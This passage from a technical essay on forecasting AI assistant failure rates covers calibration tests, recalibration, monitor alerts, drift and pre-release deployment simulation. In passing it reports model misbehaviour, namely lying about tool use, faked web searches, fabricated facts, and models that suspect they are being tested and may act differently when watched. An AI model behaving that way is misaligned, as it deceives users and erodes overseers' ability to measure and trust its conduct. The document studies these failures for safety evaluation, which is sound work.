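The first term is the calibration error. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' failure rates lie from the average, and a larger value improves the score. The last is uncertainty, which depends only on how common failures are. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the formula to Murphy, who published it in 1973. In the example, uncertainty is 0.0900 for both forecasters. The first forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, while the second has 0.0064 of each, which cancel, so both score 0.0900.

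When failures are rare, uncertainty makes up almost the whole score, so even a forecast that is wrong by a large factor barely changes it.

The formula needs forecasts that take only a few values. If a model gives every turn a slightly different probability, each group contains one turn, and the calibration error equals the entire score. Analysts therefore put similar forecasts into bins, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the result describes the binned forecasts, whose score generally differs from the originals' score.

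### Expected and observed failures

A calibration check for hazards has four steps:

1. Keep only the turns at risk, each with the forecast made before the reply.
2. Group them by forecast, and separately by turn number.
3. In each group, add up the forecasts to get the expected number of failures, and compare it with the observed number.
4. Resample whole conversations many times, repeat the comparison, and take the middle 95% of the results as an interval.

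*Clinical risk prediction with random forests* follows much the same procedure for forecasts of sudden cardiac arrest in successive half-year periods. It divides the forecasts into ten groups and resamples patients instead of half-years, so that each patient's records stay together.

The constant-hazard model fitted earlier gives a flat 2.6% at every turn of the life table. Grouping by forecast puts all 1,850 turns together, with 48 failures expected and 48 observed. That agreement is automatic, because the 2.6% came from the same logs, and a real check needs new conversations. Grouping by turn brings back the misfit seen earlier, and the intervals show how much of it could be chance:

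| Turn | At risk | Expected failures | Observed failures | Observed/expected | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25.9 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| 2 | 500 | 13.0 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3–1.3 |
| 3 | 250 | 6.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.7–2.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.6 | 8 | 3.1 | 1.2–5.3 |

The gaps between expected and observed failures at the first three turns could be due to chance. The gap at turn 4 probably isn't, since a true hazard of 2.6% would produce eight or more failures there only about 0.5% of the time. The forecast is too low at turn 4, perhaps by a factor of three. The total hides this error because expected failures slightly exceed observed failures at turns 1 and 2.

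*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows, for any proper score, that whether a forecast is calibrated depends on the information used to group cases. The flat forecast is calibrated when nothing is known about a conversation, but not once the turn number is known. A model that reads the prefix can have the same fault, for example if it forecasts 5% at both turn 2 and turn 10 when the true rates are 2.5% and 7.5%. Only grouping by both forecast and turn would reveal this, and that takes many failures. Spreading 48 failures over five forecast groups and four turns leaves an average of 2.4 per cell, so the analyst would have to merge cells.

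### When nearly every forecast is below 1%

Many studies summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. The usual version divides forecasts into ten bins of equal width and averages the gap between the forecast and observed rates in each bin, weighted by the bin's number of cases. When failures are rare, almost every forecast lands in the bin from 0% to 10%.

Suppose 100,000 turns have a hazard of 0.02%, another 100,000 have a hazard of 0.18%, and a forecaster swaps the two values. If both groups fall in the same bin, the average forecast and the observed failure rate are both 0.1%, so the calibration error is zero. Comparing expected and observed failures within each forecast group reveals the mistake, because the group expected to have 20 failures had 180 and the other had 20 instead of 180.

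Even a correct average gap can be misleading. If the forecaster gave every turn 0.01%, the calibration error would be only 0.09 percentage points, but the ratio of observed to expected failures would be 200/20, or 10.

A calibration plot, which shows observed failure rates against forecasts, has the same problem on ordinary axes because the points crowd into one corner. On logarithmic axes, a forecast ten times too low is equally far from the diagonal whether the true hazard is 10% or 0.1%. A group with no failures has no position on a logarithmic axis, so the plot should show the upper bound on its failure rate, 3/n for n turns at risk, instead of leaving the group out.

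Bins should contain similar numbers of expected failures, not turns, because the number of failures determines the precision. With ten observed failures, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected failures runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. With 100, the interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate.

The choice of bins can still change the picture. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins. Their solution is isotonic regression, which assumes only that the true rate never falls as the forecast rises. It merges neighbouring groups that break this rule until none do, so the data determine the bins. Here is an invented example with 10,000 turns in each group:

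| Forecast | Failures | Observed rate | Rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 0.2% | 30 | 0.30% | 0.27% |
| 0.4% | 24 | 0.24% | 0.27% |
| 0.8% | 90 | 0.90% | 0.90% |

The error bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues provide assume independent cases, so an analyst with several turns per conversation should again resample conversations.

### Calibration of whole survival curves

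A forecast made before the conversation starts gives a whole survival curve. The simplest check uses one horizon. For example, the analyst groups conversations by their forecast of S(4) and compares each group's average forecast with its Kaplan-Meier estimate. A model can be calibrated at turn 4 but not at turn 10, so Haider, Hoehn and colleagues proposed D-calibration, a test of the entire curve, in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018).

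If the curves are right, 10% of conversations should fail while their predicted survival is between 100% and 90%, another 10% between 90% and 80%, and so on. D-calibration counts the failures in each of the ten intervals and uses a chi-squared test to check whether they are equal. It spreads a censored case over the intervals where the case could still fail. If predicted survival was 25% when observation stopped, the case counts as 0.2 in the interval from 20% to 30% and as 0.4 in each of the two intervals below it.

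These fractions are correct only if the forecast is correct, which is what the test is meant to check. With heavy censoring, this assumption can affect the result more than the data do. Under the flat 2.6% forecast, predicted survival after turn 4 is still just above 90%, so all 48 failures fall in the top interval. The 952 censored conversations add 52.5 to that interval and 99.9 to each of the others. The top interval therefore has a count of 100.5 where the test expects 100, and the p-value is almost exactly 1. A flat forecast of 0.52% is five times too low, implying 9.6 failures in these logs when there were 48, yet it also passes, with a p-value of about 0.14.

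Haider and colleagues acknowledged the problem for subjects censored at the very start, but Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025) showed in *A-calibration* that it is more general. In simulations with 1,000 subjects and 20% censoring, D-calibration rejected the true model only 1.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it also missed more false models. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in real data in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, which compared ten methods on 49 datasets. D-calibration rejected the neural network DeepHit in 33.8% of tests where at most 40% of cases were censored, but in only 13.3% where at least 80% were. For two other methods, the rate fell from about a quarter to zero. Other differences between the datasets may explain some of the fall, but nothing suggests that the models were better calibrated on the heavily censored ones.

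A-calibration, Simonsen and Waagepetersen's replacement for D-calibration, counts only observed failures and lowers the expected number to account for censoring. They tested a crude model based only on age in a study of 2,982 breast cancer patients, 57% of them censored. A-calibration rejected the model, with an average p-value of 0.019, while D-calibration did not, with an average of 0.34. A-calibration also divides only the range of survival probabilities that the data reach. For the flat forecast, that range is 90% to 100%, and dividing it at the four turns gives essentially the same comparison as the table of expected and observed failures.

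Other objections apply to conversations in particular. Lillelund and colleagues note that D-calibration gives a p-value, not a score for ranking forecasters, and that it isn't reliable when the point at which a conversation ends is related to its risk of failure. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that the original test assumes everyone would eventually have the event, and develops a version for cases where another event can prevent it, as when a user leaves for good. Calibration measures can also disagree. In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (2024), random survival forests were among the best models by D-calibration but looked poor on a measure that compares predicted with observed hazards.

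For turn-by-turn forecasts, the table of expected and observed failures is the better check. It requires no guesses about what would have happened after a conversation ended, and it shows the turns where the forecast is wrong.

### Repairing the forecasts

The most economical repair refits an intercept a and a slope b on the log-odds scale:

log[h′/(1 − h′)] = a + b × log[h/(1 − h)],

where h is the original forecast and h′ the repaired one. The analyst fits this as a logistic regression on turns at risk. With b fixed at 1, the intercept multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor everywhere, which for small hazards is nearly the ratio of observed to expected failures. A slope below 1 means that the original forecasts were too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept that leaves 0.1% unchanged, a forecast of 0.01% becomes 0.03% and one of 1% becomes 0.32%.

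Correcting the predicted total does not correct the calibration slope. *Development and evaluation of machine learning algorithms* compared three models that predict opioid-related deaths among UK patients with chronic non-cancer pain. All three had an average ratio of expected to observed risk of 1.00, but their slopes at 12 months were 0.86, 1.30 and 1.56. The first model's forecasts were too spread out and the other two models' forecasts were too close together, though the interval for the third slope (0.78 to 2.34) included 1.

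Isotonic regression can also repair calibration by replacing each forecast with the merged rate for its group. It can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it has to estimate every step separately. The lowest step often contains no failures, so it needs a prior to avoid a forecast of zero.

Neither method can repair the flat 2.6% forecast, because both adjust equal forecasts equally. Repairing it requires a separate offset (intercept) for each turn. At turn 4, the offset would multiply the odds by about 3.3, raising the forecast to 8%.

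The usual standard errors determine how many failures each repair needs. With d failures, the 95% interval for a rare failure rate runs from the estimate divided by about exp(1.96/√d) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. That factor is 2.0 for 8 failures, 1.3 for 50 and 1.2 for 100. The standard error of the slope is about 1/(σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts' log odds among the turns that failed.

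| Repair | Failures needed for about 20% precision |
|---|---|
| Intercept only | 100 |
| Intercept and slope | 100 if σ is 1, 400 if σ is 0.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 100 for each step |
| Turn-specific offsets | 100 for each turn |

For the slope, 20% precision means an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. These figures are rough. A developer with 30 failures may still gain from refitting the intercept if the forecasts are off by a factor of five, but estimating ten offsets from so few failures would mostly fit noise.

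Partial pooling makes small counts more usable. For turn 4, adding five imaginary failures to both the observed and the expected number changes their ratio from 3.1 to 13/7.6, or 1.7. The repaired forecast is 4.4%, which lies between the flat rate and the rate implied by the eight observed failures.

Repairing hazards is safer than repairing cumulative risks, because a cumulative risk computed from repaired hazards can't fall over time. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* describes recalibrating forecasts separately at one, five and ten years where they were off. Separate corrections like these could leave the five-year risk lower than the one-year risk.

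Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that recalibrating a forecast can remove its calibration error but can't recover information that the forecast left out. Turn-specific offsets work on the flat forecast because they add the turn number, which that forecast leaves out. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also show that an average of calibrated forecasts may not be calibrated, so a developer who averages two models should recalibrate the average. The developer must fit the repair on one set of conversations and test it on another, without splitting any conversation between the two.

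### When an alert changes the outcome

All these checks assume that nobody acts on the forecasts. Suppose a monitor correctly forecasts a 20% chance of failure on each of 1,000 turns, and each forecast triggers an alert that switches the conversation to a more careful model, which halves the risk. Only 100 failures occur instead of the expected 200, so the monitor appears to forecast twice the true risk.

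Recalibrating on these logs would lead the monitor to forecast 10% for the same kind of turn. If the alert threshold is 15%, the alerts would stop, the more careful model would no longer step in, and the failure rate would return to 20%.

A forecast can give either the chance of failure if nobody intervenes or the chance of failure under the current alert policy, and the forecaster has to specify which. The first is the one to use when deciding whether a monitor should intervene. The second is suited to predicting how many failures users will see. Logs from a working monitor are enough to check only the second.

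Silent alerts let a developer check how well the monitor forecasts failures when nobody intervenes. The monitor runs on live conversations and records its forecasts, but nobody sees them and nothing changes in response. This is suitable before launch and for failures that do little harm. For dangerous failures, the developer can generate the reply the assistant would have given, grade it and withhold it from the user. This shows whether the assistant would have failed at that turn without exposing the user to the failure. It doesn't show what would have happened later, because the user will respond to a different reply.

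Silent alerts cannot show whether acting on an alert helps. For that, the developer can randomise, for example by acting on 90% of alerts and leaving the other 10% alone. Here is an invented result for 100,000 turns:

| Turns | Number | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |
| Alert, acted on | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Alert, left alone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Acting on an alert lowered the failure rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 13. The 1,000 alerts left alone also allow a fair test of calibration. Each represents ten alerts, so without any intervention there would have been about 900 + 10 × 200 = 2,900 failures. A monitor whose forecasts add up to 2,900 is therefore calibrated overall, even though the logs contain only 2,000 failures.

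An intervention at turn 3 also affects the rest of the conversation, and it may only delay a failure until turn 5. To measure the lasting effect, the developer should randomise once, at the first alert, and keep the conversation in the same group until it ends. The developer should then compare failures over several later turns, counting every conversation in its assigned group even if a reviewer never acted on it. Comparing only the alerts that reviewers handled would mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of which cases reviewers chose.

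The experiment must be larger when a smaller share of alerts is followed by a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention halves the risk of failure, a developer needs about 200 alerts in each group if the risk starts at 20%, and about 4,700 if it starts at 1%.

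## Forecasting for users and models that keep changing

Recalibration fits a forecast to logged conversations, so the correction lasts only while new conversations resemble them. For an AI assistant, that may be only weeks.

An assistant's failure rate holds only for its base population, which changes whenever the developer releases a model, rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's first message) or adds a tool. Users also change as they learn what the assistant can do and bring it different problems. A new grader can change the measured rate even if the replies stay the same. In the ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues used, the conversations with GPT-5.1 cover four weeks, from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and those with GPT-5.2 begin two days later.

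### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability may differ from one classification to the next (Hájek 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). The conversation about whether 91 is prime is about arithmetic, involves a user who claims expertise, and has reached turn 6. The assistant may fail at a different rate in each of these three classes of conversation, so it is unclear which rate is the chance of failure here. Philosophers usually raised the problem against frequentists, who define probability as a share of cases, but Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability face it too. His answer is to treat conditional probability as basic. On that view, a 10% chance of failure has no definite meaning until the forecaster states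 what it is conditional on.

A narrower class isn't automatically better, because it contains fewer cases. The narrowest class for the conversation about 91 has one member. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that data can't settle the probability of a single case, but they argue that the problem shrinks for someone who makes many forecasts. Suppose two forecasters agree on the overall failure rate but disagree about 20,000 particular turns, where one gives 0.3% and the other 0.05%. Those turns form a reference class in which one forecaster expects 60 failures and the other 10. The actual count will show that at least one of them is wrong, and correcting that forecast reduces the disagreement. When failures are rare, this comparison requires many turns. With only 1,000 turns, the forecasters would expect 3 failures and 0.5, and the actual count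 could easily fit both forecasts.

### The same model with different users

Suppose an assistant has a hazard of 0.05% in ordinary contexts and 1% in difficult ones, such as heated arguments. Neither hazard changes, but difficult contexts grow from 2% of turns to 10%:

| Ordinary/difficult turns | Contribution of ordinary turns | Contribution of difficult turns | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
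| 98/2 | 0.049% | 0.020% | 0.069% |
| 90/10 | 0.045% | 0.100% | 0.145% |

The average hazard more than doubles, even though the assistant handles each kind of message as before. At these averages, the chance of a failure within 20 turns rises from about 1.4% to 2.9%. Someone who saw only the averages would probably conclude that the model had gotten worse.

A developer who knows the hazard in each context can forecast for the new mix without any new failure labels. Write h(c) for the hazard in context c and w(c) for that context's share of turns at risk in the new population. Then

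forecast hazard = sum over c of w(c) × h(c).

The mix also changes from turn to turn, as the riskier conversations fail and some users leave. A forecast for turn 10 should therefore use the mix among conversations that reach turn 10 without having failed.

Reweighting makes the forecast less precise. If the old logs contain 100,000 graded turns, about 98,000 are ordinary, with 49 failures, and 2,000 are difficult, with 20. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.053% to 0.085% for the old mix and 0.10% to 0.19% for the new mix. The second interval is wider because most of the forecast now depends on the 20 failures in difficult turns. For the new mix, the 100,000 old turns give about as much precision as 27,000 turns from the new population would.

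The formula also assumes that the hazard within each context stays the same. This can be false when a context mixes turns with different hazards. Suppose half of the difficult turns in the old logs had a hazard of 0.2% and half had 1.8%, and all the growth in difficult turns came from the riskier half. The true average would then be 0.209% instead of 0.145%. Dividing the contexts more finely would fix this but leave fewer failures in each.

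Reweighting doesn't help with contexts that are missing from the old logs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast a small model's failures on 891 prompts of a different and harsher kind. In nine of ten runs, the forecast error was larger than when both sets had the same mix of prompts.

### Noticing drift

The mix of contexts is much easier to monitor than the failure rate. A random sample of 200 turns would contain, on average, 4 difficult ones under the old mix and 20 under the new, a difference that is easy to detect. Even 10,000 graded turns would contain only about 7 failures under the old mix and 14 or 15 under the new. An alarm set at 12 failures would go off by chance in 5% of samples from the old mix and would catch the change only 78% of the time.

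A change in how the assistant responds won't show up in the mix of situations. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes comparing the distribution of replies in each type of situation with the distribution at launch or at the previous check. One measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each kind of reply. If the replies were 70% refusals, 29% safe answers and 1% failures at launch, and are now 60%, 38% and 2%, the total variation is ½ × (10 + 9 + 1), or 10 percentage points.

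The comparison with launch is needed because a drift of one point a week will never look large when each week's replies are compared only with the previous week's. Sampling noise makes the distance positive even if nothing has changed, so the developer should first measure how far apart two random halves of one week's replies usually are. The distance is also insensitive to rare failures, since a tenfold rise in their rate, from 0.05% to 0.5%, changes it by only 0.45 points.

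### How much old data to keep

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how quickly test results go out of date when the model stays the same. They ran 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, such as news questions and patents to classify, and used scores on older items to predict scores on newer ones. The errors grew steadily with the age of the older items. Predicting each year's score from the previous year alone, instead of from the average of all earlier years, cut the average error by about a third. At monthly intervals the reduction was about a fifth, and methods that smoothed the scores or followed their trend did better still. Newer items weren't always harder. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested separately, did worse on recent items in a citation task but better on recent news questions.

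In most of these tests, every period supplied plenty of right and wrong answers. When failures are rare, the latest week may contain too few to use alone. A compromise is to give older weeks less weight, with the weight halving after a fixed number of weeks, called the half-life. Suppose a developer grades 10,000 turns a week and finds about ten failures:

| Data used | Precision equivalent to | 95% interval, as a factor either way | Time to register half of a sudden change |
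|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week only | 10 failures | 1.9 | under 1 week |
| Half-life of 1 week | 30 failures | 1.4 | 1 week |
| Half-life of 4 weeks | 116 failures | 1.2 | 4 weeks |
| Half-life of 26 weeks | 750 failures | 1.07 | 26 weeks |

The developer can choose a half-life by calculating what each candidate would have forecast for every past week and comparing the log scores. After a new model is released, it is usually better to restart the estimate, using the old model's failure rate as a prior that counts as a limited number of turns.

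Failure rates at OpenAI seem to change quickly. Williams and colleagues found that in the typical category, the failure rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. They note that changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Noise probably explains some too, because their GPT-5.1 sample averages about 50,000 conversations a week, and a failure with a rate of 5 in 100,000 would appear only two or three times a week.

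### Simulating a release before it happens

A model that nobody has used yet has no failure logs to reweight or discount. OpenAI's answer is deployment simulation, which puts the new model into conversations that users had with the old one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample user turns uniformly from recent conversations, keeping each conversation up to that message.
2. Hold this prefix fixed and have the new model write the next reply.
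3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze the instructions to the graders, and use the share of failures in each category as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The test covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 20 failure categories range from harassment to lying about tools. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. GPT-5.4's actual failure rates come from about 700,000 conversations over two weeks, starting a week after its release.

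Real prefixes also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and that recognition could change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of conventional tests.

#### Direction and size

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. For smaller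 changes, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some failures are always much more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

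#### The preregistered test

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues preregistered a binomial log score, which applies the log score to counts. For a forecast p and K failures among N replies, it is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N.

The test averages the difference between two methods' scores over the categories. If the methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore recomputes the average for every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as much as the actual average does.

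| Forecasts | p-value against repeating the previous model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors. One made Challenging Prompts look worse than they were. The other put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which unfairly penalised the forecast that repeated the previous rates. Because the team corrected these errors so late, Williams and colleagues say the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

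The study does not support the claim that simulation forecasts better than repeating the previous model's rates. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average, and the average depends mostly on common failures. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 per 100,000, while the previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. Without this category, simulation would have had the better average score. For lying about tools, simulation was much more accurate, forecasting 198 when the previous rate was 65 and the actual rate was 207.

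The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is some evidence that the simulation detects real changes, but the previous rate predicts poorly in categories selected for large changes, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

The largest miss was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches described earlier. The simulation forecast 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

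### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

A miss like this has two possible causes. GPT-5.4's users may have written different messages from GPT-5.2's, or the simulation may not have reproduced the conditions of the real product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two factors:

forecast/actual = (rate on old prefixes/rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes/actual).

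The first factor is the error from changed prefixes, and the second is the error from an unfaithful environment. These errors can partly cancel. If old prefixes raise a forecast to 1.5 times the true value and the environment halves it, the result is 25% too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than about 2.5 times, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking miss. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was sampling the replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this.

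The result is fairly reassuring about changing users, because the old prefixes distorted none of the 20 rates by more than about 2.5 times, even though they contained another model's replies as well as older messages. But one company released all of these models within a few months. A release that gives users a major new ability could change their messages much more.

Tools are harder to reproduce, because an unreleased model can't safely edit real files or send real requests. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second model generate the tools' responses. A judge then compared a session's real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. At first the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the rate expected from guessing, once the second model had the original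 session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

#### Later forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July 2026, the median error from the environment had fallen to 1.2 times for disallowed content. But the changes to the pipeline meant that OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 weren't comparable with the new measurements, so OpenAI could no longer check them fairly.

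The same system card forecasts 8.6 harassment failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the measured rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4. This sevenfold difference can't be attributed to the model alone, because the traffic and the simulation pipeline also changed, and OpenAI notes that its policies and graders evolve over time.

Comparing two simulations removes some of these problems. If a flaw in the environment halves both models' failure rates, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol this way, giving both models the same prefixes on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

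The ratio is misleading if the flaw affects one model more than the other. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so open suspicion doesn't explain the difference, though a model could suspect a test without writing that down.

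### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't get OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

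Sheahan and Carroll tested more models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000, the actual rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. That accuracy is good enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to show that a product meets a target.

Errors were largest for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat's older chats. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times as large as those in other categories. The exact figure is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, six of which involve tools or long tasks. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0.

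WildChat is probably an even weaker guide to late turns, since most of its conversations are so short.

### From prevalence to a hazard

Deployment simulation measures per-turn prevalence. It doesn't measure the hazard of a first failure or give separate rates for each turn. Estimating that hazard would require grading every earlier reply in each prefix, dropping prefixes that already contain a failure, and grouping the rest by turn number. At a failure rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 prefixes would contain about 20 failures, enough for only two or three broad groups of turns.

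Even then, the prefixes would come from conversations that the old model had survived, and the new model might survive different ones. Suppose half of all conversations are about arithmetic and half about medicine. The old model has a hazard of 10% in arithmetic and 1% in medicine, while the new model has a hazard of 1% in arithmetic and 10% in medicine. By turn 10, only 30% of the old model's surviving conversations are about arithmetic. Running the new model on them gives a hazard of 0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 10%, or 7.3%. But 70% of the new model's own surviving conversations would be about arithmetic at that turn, and its hazard would be 3.7%.

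Weighting can correct for this. Each prefix at turn t gets the weight

product over u from 1 to t − 1 of [1 − h_new(u)]/[1 − h_old(u)],

where h_new(u) and h_old(u) are the two models' hazards at turn u in that kind of conversation. At turn 10, this is (0.99/0.90)^9, or 2.36, for arithmetic and 0.42 for medicine, which brings the estimate down to 3.7%. Estimating h_new(u) means running the new model at the earlier turns as well.

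The weights can't correct for how users would have replied to the new model. A user who got a firmer answer at turn 3 might have dropped the subject or pushed harder, but the prefix contains only the user's reply to the old model. For a full hazard forecast, the developer should start from real opening messages and let the new model talk with a simulated user until the first failure or a fixed limit. Simulated users are another source of environment error, which the developer can estimate in advance by running the old model with the same simulated users and comparing its hazards with those in its real logs. After release, the developer can compare the forecast with real first failures, turn by turn.

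Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates of prevalence in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This is a reason not to simulate extra turns when forecasting prevalence, but it is weak evidence about the hazard at turn 15, which depends on the new model's fourteen earlier replies.

### What a forecast must state

A forecast can be checked only if two people would agree on which turns it covers and what counts as a failure. A hypothetical forecast for the assistant with ordinary and difficult contexts gives an average hazard of 0.145% per turn, with a 95% interval from 0.10% to 0.19%.

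| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with the system prompt of 1 June and web search switched on |
| Traffic window | English conversations from 1 to 28 May, reweighted to 10% difficult contexts |
| Grader | Version 7 of the grader and its instructions, with rates corrected for its measured errors |
| Eligible turns | Turns 1 to 20 with no earlier failure, excluding conversations with attached files |
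| Horizon | The next reply; also 2.9% for a first failure within 20 turns, if every conversation lasts that long |
| Expiry date | 31 July, or sooner if the model, system prompt or tools change, or if difficult contexts exceed 15% of turns |

The model version has to include the system prompt and tools, because changing either can change the hazard. The forecast also has to be conditional on the conversation lasting until the horizon, because many real conversations end sooner.

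Past forecasts can help set the expiry date. If errors at this developer have typically doubled after two months, a forecast that must be accurate to within a factor of 1.5 should expire sooner. A successful check covers only the period when it took place. The GPT-5.4 check covered days 7 to 21 after release, so it provides no direct evidence about the third month.

The developer should keep the original grader and simulation pipeline working until the forecast expires, even after building better ones. Otherwise the forecast may become impossible to check, as happened with GPT-5.5.
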